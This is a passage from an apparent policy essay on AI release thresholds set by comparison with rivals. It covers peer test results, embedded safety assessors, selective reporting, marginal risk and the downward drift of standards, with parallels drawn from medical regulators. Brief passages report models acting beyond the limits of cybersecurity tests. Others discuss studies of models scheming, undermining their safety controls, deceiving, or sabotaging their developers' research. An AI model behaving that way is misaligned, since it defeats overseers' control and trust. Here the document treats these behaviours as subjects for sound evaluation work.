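The tests ran with filters relaxed, so they showed what the models themselves tended to do, not how the deployed products behave. Ordinary users of ChatGPT or Claude might have met further protections. A third company would therefore overstate its case if it cited GPT-4.1's cooperation with attackers as proof of what the public could already get.

A joint exercise also needs a willing rival and a good deal of staff time. Anthropic expected such collaborations to remain a small part of its testing and saw more promise in publishing test materials for everyone to use. OpenAI thought independent evaluators such as AISI and CAISI could help standardise the software.

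### Independent evaluators

An evaluator that tests several developers' models in one set-up, as AISI did with its hacking tasks, avoids many of these problems. Its results can still be imprecise if they come from few runs, as with AISI's ten runs per model on the long simulated attack. A developer therefore can't assume a government result is accurate enough to set a threshold.

Outside testers can also find problems that don't show up in a developer's average, as AISI did with GPT-6 Astra's simulated supply-chain attacks. A rival deciding whether Astra was a good standard for its own model would need to see both AISI's finding and OpenAI's more favourable average.

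Some outside assessments involve no new tests. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes robustness assessments, where outsiders apply their own methods, from confirmatory assessments, where they check whether the developer ran its tests properly and whether the results support its conclusions. When a developer bases a release threshold on a rival's report, a confirmatory assessment can make that report much better evidence with modest effort. But it can't make two incompatible tests comparable, so someone may still have to retest both models.

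Independence doesn't guarantee a well-run test either. In August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two outside testing partners had found incidents in which its models acted beyond the intended boundaries of cybersecurity tests. Some of these tests lower safeguards to measure capability, and OpenAI stressed that such settings don't show how its public models normally behave. Reports from outside evaluators should specify test settings as carefully as company reports.

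Governments can test an open-weight Chinese model without its developer's help, but they rely largely on developers' consent for deeper access to closed American models. In *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI*, OpenAI describes its agreements with both institutes as voluntary. A company that expects a poor result could decline to take part, so the lack of an independent result shouldn't count in its favour.

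### What OpenAI's new assessors may publish

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced on 16 November 2026 that four outside organisations had agreed to work more closely with the company. An embedded assessor works inside the company, with access to material that outside testers rarely see. This access matters because some of the worst failures can occur while a company is using a model internally, long before anyone tests the finished version, as Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues. The quality of a company's monitoring also matters, and a test of the model alone can't measure it.

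Apollo Research, which studies scheming in AI models, will place six people at OpenAI for four months. They will look for signs that models try to undermine their own safety controls, and check whether OpenAI would notice. METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will review OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside models, will help monitor and debug training.

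Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the clearest publication terms. Transluce controls its report's conclusions and takes no payment from OpenAI, though OpenAI covers computing costs. OpenAI sees the report first and may request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce may disclose whether those restrictions significantly affected its conclusions, and which requests for access OpenAI refused. It may not publish results about models that exist only inside OpenAI. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted report.

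Apollo Research will publish two reports. According to the terms quoted by thezvi, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits Apollo's conclusions. Goodfire will also publish some findings, although its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

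OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September, and critics think this falls well short. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, objected that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessment and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. Assessors can ask to speak to people OpenAI hasn't approved in advance. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI often approves the members of the assessors' teams.

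Screening staff for security risks is reasonable, but a company that also controls the questions, the interviews and the evidence can influence a report without editing it. The right to disclose the company's refusals is therefore probably the most valuable term in these agreements, because it lets readers know when evidence is missing and lower their confidence accordingly.

For peer thresholds, the reports will be useful mainly for confirming published results. Other developers could use Transluce's review to judge how far to trust OpenAI's published alignment scores. None of the four projects includes a comparison with a rival's model, and developers can't set a numerical limit from a conclusion without its supporting figures. The ban on discussing internal models is a particular problem for Anthropic's policy, which requires strong evidence about competitors that may not have released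 their most capable models yet.

Assessors' reports may also be out of date. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI wants time to fix the problems assessors find before the findings are published. This is sensible for a dangerous flaw, but the report should then give the dates of the test and the fix. If another developer is going to rely on the report, it should also include a new test of the repaired model.

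### An order of acceptance

When a result would loosen a threshold, a developer should rank the evidence as follows:

1. An independent evaluator's test of both models in one set-up, with published figures and settings. This can be enough by itself if the result is precise enough.
2. A joint exercise. This is enough only if an outsider has reviewed the tests and the safeguards match those in use.
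3. The releasing developer's own test of the rival. An outsider must have repeated it or checked the full record.
4. The rival's own report. An admission of weak safeguards is believable, but it only justifies a proper comparison.

When a rival's report supports a stricter threshold, the developer should act on it first and question it afterwards. If a rival credibly reports a 2% failure rate, Heron's developer could adopt 2% provisionally and run a matched test to check whether the rival achieved it. Without that test, a company could slow its competitors by exaggerating how safe its own model was. Any credible result justifies more testing, even if it is unconfirmed.

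Good sources may still disagree, as outside evaluators did about the biological abilities of GPT-6.2 Astra. Until someone explains such a disagreement, the developer should use whichever result gives the stricter threshold. Averaging the results would make little sense if the evaluators had measured different skills.

### When a result expires

Peer results go out of date quickly. OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of their joint exercise less than two months after testing ended, but by then OpenAI had launched GPT-5, and Anthropic had tested Claude Opus 4.1 and found it significantly better than Opus 4 at resisting misuse. The published scores still described the older models accurately, but they were no longer a good guide to either company's best models.

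A result should stop supporting a looser threshold as soon as one of four things happens.

- The source retracts the result or makes a correction that could change the comparison.
- The rival changes or withdraws the model, or strengthens its safeguards. An open-weight model is different, because copies of the old version remain available.
- The benchmark breaks. Its answers may have leaked, its grader may have proved unreliable, or the models may have reached a ceiling, as o1 and o3 perhaps did when they tied at 59% in virology.
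- Someone finds a new failure that the original test missed. If a new jailbreak works on the rival, testers should try it on both models before anyone adjusts the threshold.

Results for hosted models also need a time limit, because developers may change these models without announcing it. Three months would be a reasonable default, since it leaves time to complete a release decision but the next decision would usually need new evidence.

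When the evidence expires, the developer should immediately return to its ordinary threshold. For a hosted model, that could mean restoring a classifier or restricting access while testers repeat the comparison. A developer can't recall an open-weight model, so it should demand stronger proof before release and repeat any decisive test just before publishing the weights.

A result that made the threshold stricter can still count after the model that achieved it is retired. But if the result is retracted, there is no longer proof that any model achieved it, and a newly found jailbreak may show that the true figure was higher than reported. The developer should keep the stricter threshold while testers check, then change it if the new evidence justifies a change.

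### Choosing the flattering result

With so many sources, a developer could pick the one that makes its model look best. Suppose four testers report failure rates of 3%, 4%, 5% and 8% for the same rival model. Each may have used a defensible method. If Heron's failure rate is 4% and its developer quotes only the 8% result, Heron seems twice as safe as the rival, although two of the four results suggest it is no safer.

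Searching across rivals and tests makes this worse. Take a non-inferiority test that would wrongly pass Heron 2.5% of the time if it were worse than a rival by the full permitted margin. With three rivals and five tests, the developer has 15 chances. If the results were independent and Heron were that much worse in every comparison, the chance of at least one false pass would be

1 − (1 − 0.025)¹⁵ ≈ 32%.

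Real results would overlap, which usually lowers the figure, but it would still be well above 2.5%. The published claim could be misleading even if every individual calculation were correct.

The usual reply is that the developer should name its tests and peers in advance. Reed and colleagues similarly recommend that developers publicly register a set of results that would indicate substantially higher risk than expected. They don't think the set has to bind the developer, because testers may learn something that justifies a different interpretation.

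Naming a comparison in advance prevents a developer from choosing the winning one after seeing all 15, but the developer can still make a biased choice at the start. Rivals' scores are often public, and a developer can guess its new model's strengths from earlier versions. After the 2025 exercise, for example, a company whose models rarely refused could have named the number of right answers as its measure, while a company with cautious models could have named the number of false ones. Both would have kept their promise, and each would probably have looked better than the other on the measure it chose.

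The rule therefore needs an independent evaluator. Before testing any version of the new model, the developer should give the evaluator a dated list of the rivals, tests, sources and margins it will use, and the decision each outcome would support. The evaluator should add its own private tests. After testing, the developer should publish every result on the list, including any it decided not to rely on.

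The developer may add tests later, but these should only be able to tighten the threshold. If a named benchmark breaks, the evaluator should choose the replacement without seeing how the new model performed. The developer can still use its judgement in the final decision, but readers will be able to see which results it overruled.

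## Does judging releases against rivals make the field safer?

Even accurate comparisons between models can lead to harmful decisions. Comparing with rivals makes the field safer when it pushes a careless developer to catch up with a careful one. Using a rival's carelessness to justify a release is harder to defend. It can be right if the same attackers would otherwise do the same damage with the rival's model. But if developers generally reason this way, the total risk can grow while each truthfully reports that its own contribution is small.

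### The case for counting only the added risk

Suppose 1,000 people each send one disguised request for help with a weapon. Heron gives usable help on 4% of such requests, and an equally capable rival does so on 9%. If everyone uses Heron, 40 people get help, compared with 90 if Heron's developer withholds it and everyone uses the rival instead. Some people would presumably give up rather than switch, but withholding Heron reduces the number who get help only if fewer than about 44% of the 1,000 switch (40 ÷ 90 ≈ 0.44).

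Anthropic is more concerned with who leads the industry. It argues that a lone pause would let careless developers set the pace and leave responsible ones unable to do safety research. It acknowledges that this situation has not yet arisen and presents its 2026 policy as preparation for it. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi relays Nathan Calvin's list of criticisms, which includes a much shorter version of the argument, Anthropic's comment that "you can't do safety from second place".

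Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on that policy but speaks only for himself, also argues that a developer can describe a risk more candidly if doing so doesn't automatically halt its business. Under the old policy, finding that a model had crossed a high capability threshold could have forced Anthropic to stop development. He doesn't think the company made unreasonable judgements, but he felt strong pressure to conclude that the threshold was still some way off.

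Karnofsky also expects a long period in which a developer can't show that the risk from its models is low but can't convince anyone else that it is high. Anthropic strengthened its protections against biological and chemical misuse in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky thinks a company that paused alone on such inconclusive evidence would look alarmist and make it easier for its competitors to raise money and recruit.

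Even some of OpenAI's critics see merit in its clause on rivals. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* suggests that the clause could make it easier for the company to admit that its safeguards are inadequate. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thezvi says it creates a good incentive if everyone agrees on what counts as dangerous. A reckless company gains less from going first if its competitors may follow, and OpenAI would have to publicize the recklessness.

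### The case against

The calculation with 1,000 requests assumes that people who fail with Heron give up. A determined attacker would try the rival next. If the two models' failures were independent, the chance of getting help from at least one would be

1 − (1 − 0.04)(1 − 0.09) ≈ 12.6%.

If only the rival's model were on the market, 9% of attackers would get help. Releasing Heron would raise that to 12.6%, which is another 36 attackers in every 1,000. The real increase would probably be smaller, because a request that gets past one model's safeguards is more likely to get past another's. But a safer model reduces misuse only if attackers use it instead of the less safe one, and the rival's model would still be available after Heron's release.

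Every developer can also make the same argument. Once one company has released a dangerous model, a second can say that its own model adds little risk, and a third can point to the first two. If the first company then considers withdrawing its model, it can point to the other two as a reason to keep it available. Each company is then using the others' decisions to justify its own, and none has a reason to withdraw its model.

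Critics raised this worry as soon as OpenAI published its clause in April 2025. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reports that the AI critic Gary Marcus thought the wording foreshadowed a race to the bottom, and that competitive pressure governed the company's decisions more than safety did. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, also described an accelerating race to the bottom, but his quoted statement was about companies racing to build smarter-than-human systems despite risks they admit, and didn't mention the clause.

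thezvi, the pen name of Zvi Mowshowitz, is closer to the middle. He accepts that a rival's release sometimes changes what a precaution can achieve, but thinks a company could easily use this as an excuse when it doesn't apply, especially if the rival is well behind. He also worries that two companies could each accuse the other of recklessness. If they measured safeguards on a single scale, they couldn't both satisfy OpenAI's condition of being more protective than the other. With several measures they could. One might cite its better classifiers while the other cited its stricter checks on customers, and both could relax something.

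A further weakness in the argument about staying in front is that a careful developer may speed up the others. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic's first Risk Report names three ways this can happen: rivals can train on the answers of Anthropic's models, work out its methods, or see that a new kind of product makes money. thezvi thinks Anthropic does more good than harm overall, but he points out that its case for existing supports moving fast relative to others, not everyone moving faster together.

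This makes it difficult to treat the risk from rivals as fixed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a set chance of disaster, because the risks depend heavily on choices by developers and governments. He is surely right, and the same point counts against a marginal argument that treats other companies' choices as given. Anthropic's definition covers only risks that other systems "unavoidably" pose, and a risk that Anthropic's own releases help to create is at best partly unavoidable.

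A developer can also slow down without giving up its position. Mathur reports Amodei's estimate in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that leading American companies are often only a few months apart, while Chinese models are generally six to 12 months behind American ones. If "a few" means three, Anthropic's six-week postponement could lose it nearly half of its lead over an American rival, but no more than about a quarter of its lead over a Chinese one. The company accepted that loss without a binding commitment from its competitors.

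Karnofsky was concerned about a much longer pause, so the postponement doesn't refute him. He thinks that protecting a model from theft by the best-resourced states, which the old policy would eventually have required, might mean stopping or severely restricting development for years. A company could reasonably accept a six-week delay and refuse a three-year one. But anyone who argues that a careful developer mustn't fall behind has to estimate how far behind it would fall, and a short delay to one release may not set it back far.

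### Five models and one disaster

Much of this disagreement depends on whether the risks from different models add up. Suppose five developers each have a model that, if it were the only one available, would create a 1% yearly chance of a particular disaster.

If the five risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is

1 − (1 − 0.01)⁵ ≈ 4.9%.

If the five models are perfect substitutes for the same attacker, the total risk stays at 1%, because the attacker needs only one of them. Most real cases probably lie in between. In the middle row of the table, 0.8 percentage points of each model's risk come from attackers who would use any of the five, and 0.2 points are specific to that model.

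| Relation between the risks | Total yearly risk | Fall if one developer withdraws | Fall if all five withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 4.9% | 0.96 points | 4.9 points |
| Mostly shared | 1.8% | 0.2 points | 1.8 points |
| Perfect substitutes | 1% | None | 1 point |

When the risks are independent, the marginal argument fails because each model adds almost its full 1% to the total. When the models are perfect substitutes, each developer can correctly say that withdrawing its model alone would achieve nothing, and a report that gives only the effect of single withdrawals would show zero for all five models. Yet the five developers together create the whole risk, and they could remove it by acting together.

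Misuse fits the substitution case better than loss of control does, because an attacker looking for help with malware may not care which model provides it. But if a developer's badly trained model sabotages the company's own research, another badly trained model elsewhere doesn't make that sabotage any less likely or less harmful. A developer therefore has very little basis for excusing its own alignment problems by pointing to a rival's.

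Alignment failures might not be independent, though. If all five developers use the same flawed training method, their models might fail in the same year. The chance of at least one disaster could then be close to 1%, but that low figure wouldn't be reassuring, because five disasters might happen together.

Models can also be more dangerous in combination. Suppose one model is good at designing an attack but refuses to write code, and another will write any code but plans poorly. Each might add little risk alone, but an attacker could use one to design the attack and the other to write the code. The marginal risk of releasing the second model could therefore be larger than testing it alone would show.

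### How to tell which case applies

The most direct evidence would be what attackers do after a developer stops them. Suppose a company bans 200 accounts for trying to build malware and shares identifying details with other developers, who recognise 30 of the same people within a month. In that case, at least 15% would have moved to another model. The true share could be much higher, because nobody can see who is running an open-weight model on their own computers. Police investigations and traces left in malware might reveal some of those cases.

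Withholding a model or strengthening its safeguards prevents a good deal of harm if most blocked attackers give up, but much less if most succeed with another model, because the models are then close substitutes. There are probably attackers of both kinds. A well-organised criminal group will try several models, while someone acting on impulse may only try the chatbot already on their phone. A popular model can therefore add more misuse than a more capable but obscure one.

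New releases provide a second kind of evidence. When a capable open-weight model comes out, investigators can check whether the total number of attacks rises or attackers merely switch models. The number of attacks will also change for unrelated reasons, so investigators would need to look at several releases and several types of crime. Catastrophic attacks are rare or absent, so investigators would have to use less serious misuse as a guide to them.

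Before release, developers can compare *which* dangerous tasks each model completes. If Heron and a rival complete the same 50 tasks out of 100, an attacker with access to the rival gains no new task from Heron. If each completes 50 but they share only 25, Heron gives that attacker 25 new tasks, even though the overall scores are identical. Developers would need to run the tests repeatedly, because two copies of the same model may also succeed on different tasks by chance.

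For alignment, it would help to know whether models from different companies fail in the same situations. Testers could find out by giving several models the same opportunities to deceive or exceed their permissions. If the models failed on different tasks, that would suggest each one adds its own problems. Shared failures might point to a common cause, which would be worth fixing across the industry.

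A developer shouldn't assume perfect substitution until it has evidence of this kind. That assumption makes the strongest case for release, and the existence of an equally capable rival is not enough to show that it holds.

### How standards drift downwards

Even if each comparison is reasonable, a series of them can go badly wrong. Suppose each new model may have a failure rate one percentage point higher than the latest release on the market. If the first model is at 4%, the next may be at 5% and the one after that at 6%. Ten releases later the rate can be 14%, and nobody has broken the rule:

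4% + 10 × 1 point = 14%.

A proportional margin can be worse. A 25% margin also permits an increase from 4% to 5% at first, but ten steps would take the rate to about 37%.

If five companies took turns, the failure rate would reach 14% after only two releases from each. A predecessor threshold would easily catch this version of the drift, because the first company's failure rate would double from 5% to 10% between its two models, even though each model was only a point worse than the previous release from any company.

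This is a worst case because it assumes developers use the whole allowance every time. They have some incentive to do so, since strict safeguards cost money and block legitimate customers. Drift also depends on replacing the old comparator. If the original 4% model stays in the comparison set and the rule uses the best result, no later model can exceed 5%.

The Frontier Model Forum calls a similar problem with marginal risk "risk creep". Several models may each add too little risk to cross a threshold, but a lot together. If every developer may release a model that adds up to 0.2 percentage points of yearly risk, as Heron did in the first example of marginal risk, 20 releases could add up to four points. The Forum also warns that one irresponsible developer can shift the baseline for everyone. In the one-point example, a careless release at 9% would immediately allow the next model to reach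 10%.

### When the best rival sets the standard

The opposite rule requires each developer to match its best rival. If each new leader cuts the lowest failure rate by a fifth, a 4% rate falls to about 0.4% after ten rounds. Karnofsky hopes for this kind of race to the top, though he expects it to come more from what companies visibly do than from their written policies. When one company's committed staff make an improvement, other companies feel pressure to match the part that outsiders can see.

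A duty to match other developers doesn't require any of them to improve first. If every developer has a 4% failure rate, they can all comply indefinitely by staying there. A company that spends heavily to reach 2% may get good publicity for a while, but it then has to keep its next model at that level. Progress could also stop for a better reason, if the only remaining way to lower the failure rate is to refuse many harmless requests.

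The rule can also reward ignorance and secrecy. Anthropic's duty to improve begins when it has strong evidence that a competitor's protection is better, so a less scrupulous company with the same rule could avoid the duty by not looking for such evidence. A leading developer might keep an excellent result private if it wasn't confident that its next model could repeat it. Karnofsky expects Anthropic's commitments about competitors to have only small effects, good or bad, because companies find it very hard to learn about each other's safeguards and unreleased models.

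Public pressure also works best on things the public can check. A company may improve its score on a well-known jailbreak test while neglecting the security of its internal systems, which outsiders can't see. This is still better than competing to remove safeguards, but standards will tend to rise fastest where results are easiest to publish, which may not be where the danger is greatest.

### What medical regulators have learned

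Medical device regulators have decades of experience with approval by comparison. In the United States, a manufacturer can usually bring a moderate-risk device to market by showing "substantial equivalence" to a device already legally on sale, known as the predicate. The manufacturer doesn't have to prove from scratch that the new device is safe and effective.

An Institute of Medicine committee reviewed this route in *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011) and concluded that it generally doesn't establish whether a device is safe or effective. Manufacturers could use devices sold before a 1976 law as predicates, and those devices had entered the system without a systematic assessment. Even a careful comparison with one of them therefore doesn't show that a new device is safe or effective. The committee recommended replacing the process with a new system of checks before and after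 sale, but it didn't claim that devices on the market were generally unsafe.

The EU's Code of Practice has a similar gap for reference models from before July 2025, although it excludes any model that the developer has reason to believe is unacceptably risky. Later research on devices suggests that this exclusion matters.

Kadakia, Dhruva and colleagues (2023), in the medical journal JAMA, identified 156 devices cleared through this route that had Class I recalls, the most serious kind, between 2017 and 2021. Of the 127 devices whose predicates they could identify, 56 (44%) had at least one predicate with a Class I recall of its own. They also compared newer devices that had used recalled devices as predicates with matched controls. The newer devices were 6.4 times as likely as the controls to have a Class I recall (95% interval 3.6 to 11.4).

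The study was observational, so it doesn't prove that choosing a bad predicate caused the later recalls. Some types of device are riskier than others, and matching can't remove every such difference. But a shared design flaw is a plausible explanation, and a recalled predicate is a warning sign even without one. Similarly, when someone finds a serious problem with an AI model used as a comparator, developers should also recheck the models whose releases relied on it.

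Non-inferiority trials of drugs offer a closer parallel to drift, which statisticians call biocreep. Suppose a placebo cures 50% of patients, an established drug cures 70%, and each new drug may fall up to five percentage points short of the one before. Successive drugs could cure 65%, 60%, 55% and finally 50%, so the fourth new drug would be no better than the placebo.

Biocreep may not happen often. Everson-Stewart and Emerson (2010) simulated series of trials in *Bio-creep in non-inferiority clinical trials*, varying the quality of new drugs, the choice of comparator and other conditions. Biocreep was rare except when the comparator's effect changed from one trial to the next. For instance, an antibiotic might work less well after bacteria develop resistance, so researchers who rely on its old results will overestimate how well a new drug works if it is judged "no worse" than the antibiotic.

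That exception is close to normal for AI safeguards. Attackers discover new jailbreaks and share them, so an unchanged classifier that let through 4% of requests last year might let through 9% today. A developer whose new model matches the old one on today's attacks could report that nothing has got worse, even though both models now fail more than twice as often as the old one did last year.

### Where the medical comparison fails

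The medical evidence is about standards of comparison, and it doesn't support the argument that attackers will use another product anyway. An attacker who fails to cause harm with one AI model can switch to a less safe one, but a patient who receives a hip implant makes no such switch. Medical regulators' records therefore contain little evidence about substitution between AI models.

AI developers also have much less evidence from use than doctors do. Doctors can count infections, broken implants and deaths among thousands of patients. The catastrophes that concern AI developers are so rare that a dangerous standard could go unnoticed for years. And the FDA reviews a device maker's claim of equivalence, while AI companies mostly judge their own arguments against frameworks they wrote. Both differences could make drift harder to catch in AI than in medicine.

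AI models are sometimes easier to repair than implants. A developer can strengthen a hosted model's classifier for every user within hours, while no implant manufacturer can fix every patient's device that quickly. Open-weight models are more like implants in this respect, but nobody has a list of the people who have copies.

A common protection against biocreep wouldn't transfer well either. Drug regulators sometimes require a new treatment to keep at least half of the old one's proven benefit over a placebo. For an AI model, the closest equivalent to a placebo is the model with its safeguards off. If Heron would help with 80% of harmful requests without safeguards and helps with 4% with them, the safeguards cut the rate by 76 points. Requiring a new model to keep half of that reduction would allow a failure rate of 42%. Losing half the benefit might be tolerable for a headache pill that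 has fewer side effects, but the same rule would be far too lax for safeguards against helping with biological weapons.

### Ways to stop the drift

The simplest remedy is an absolute minimum standard that applies whatever rivals do, such as a fixed maximum failure rate. A developer could still use peers' results to tighten this limit, but not to loosen it. Developers could also freeze the baseline, so that every new model is compared with the same results, or limit the total loss across a series of releases. The table shows the highest failure rate each rule would permit if developers used the full one-point allowance every time.

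| Rule, starting from 4% | After 1 release | After 2 releases | After 10 releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest release plus one point | 5% | 6% | 14% |
| The same, with an absolute maximum of 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Frozen baseline of 4%, plus one point | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Latest release plus one point, with total loss limited to two points | 5% | 6% | 6% |

Under an absolute maximum, a careful company may lose ground to one that ignores it, which was Anthropic's original objection. But the maximum can be narrower than the commitments Anthropic abandoned. It could apply only to public release, so the company could still continue research under strong security or sell the model to a small group of approved customers. The company would lose revenue, which may eventually affect its research, but it wouldn't immediately lose its place at the frontier.

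A developer using a frozen baseline must choose whether to freeze the old model or its old score. Suppose the margin is one percentage point, and new jailbreaks raise the reference model's failure rate from 4% to 9%. A rule that freezes the model would now allow a failure rate of 10%. A rule that freezes the score would still allow only 5%, a limit that is much harder to meet against today's attacks than it was when the reference model was first tested. A cautious rule would require the new model to do no worse than the old one on the same current attacks, allowing for the margin, and also to stay within the original 5% limit.

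Freezing a standard for too long causes other problems because, as the Frontier Model Forum points out, threats also change for reasons unrelated to AI. A scheduled review would help, as long as the developer has to justify any loosening of the standard separately and can't loosen it by quietly changing the comparator.

A cumulative limit is more flexible because it lets a developer accept a small loss on one measure in return for a clear improvement elsewhere, such as far fewer refusals of legitimate biology questions. Once the developer has used up the two points, it must improve the failure rate before accepting another loss. The limit should count from the best level achieved, because a developer could otherwise improve by three points, lose them again and claim that nothing had changed. It should also cover all the developer's models, or the developer could spread the losses across several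 product lines.

### If a developer still relies on a rival

A company might want an exception for a genuine emergency, in which a reckless competitor's actions mean that holding to the maximum would do more harm than good. The first proposals for responsible scaling policies, which Karnofsky helped METR develop in 2023, included such an exception. Under it, a developer that kept going because of other developers would have to tell its employees, its board and governments that its work was no longer safe. Karnofsky now considers that language too strong, because the evidence is likely to be less clear than it implied. A developer could still state plainly that it can no longer show the risk is low and that it is going ahead partly because of a named rival.

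thezvi wants OpenAI to name the rival too, and to explain exactly what it did. He also suggests that a trusted third party confirm that OpenAI's model is no more capable than the rival's and has every protection the rival's has, plus more. This would prevent two companies from each choosing the measure on which it looks better. The Frontier Model Forum offers a milder proposal, in which developers commit to standards at least as strict as the current industry baseline and share enough information for others to do the same. That would help a developer that has fallen behind, but without an absolute minimum the industry baseline could itself drift.

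Better reporting would help address many small risks that add up. Besides the overall and marginal assessments that GovAI notes in Anthropic's Risk Reports, developers could estimate how much withholding a model would reduce risk if they acted alone, and how much it would if every developer with a similar model did the same. In the example with perfect substitutes, withholding a model alone would make no difference, so a single company may see no point in doing it. If every developer withheld theirs, risk would fall by one percentage point, which is what an agreement or a law could achieve.

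None of these company rules fully controls the total risk from all developers' models. If five independent models each satisfy an absolute limit of 1% a year, their combined risk can still reach 4.9%. Keeping the total to 1% would require a limit of about 0.2% for each model, and that limit would have to fall again if a sixth developer released one. Companies can't easily divide the 1% among themselves, and each would have reason to argue for a larger share.

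A regulator could set the total and decide what to do about a developer that exceeded its share. Anthropic, which favours third-party judges of safety arguments, wants countries to harmonise their standards to avoid a race to the bottom. Mathur reports that Amodei's proposed legislation would let regulators block a commercial release, or even internal training and deployment, if they found the risk unacceptable. Those powers would weaken the best argument for marginal-risk reasoning, because a regulator that could stop a careless developer would make that developer's risk much easier to avoid.
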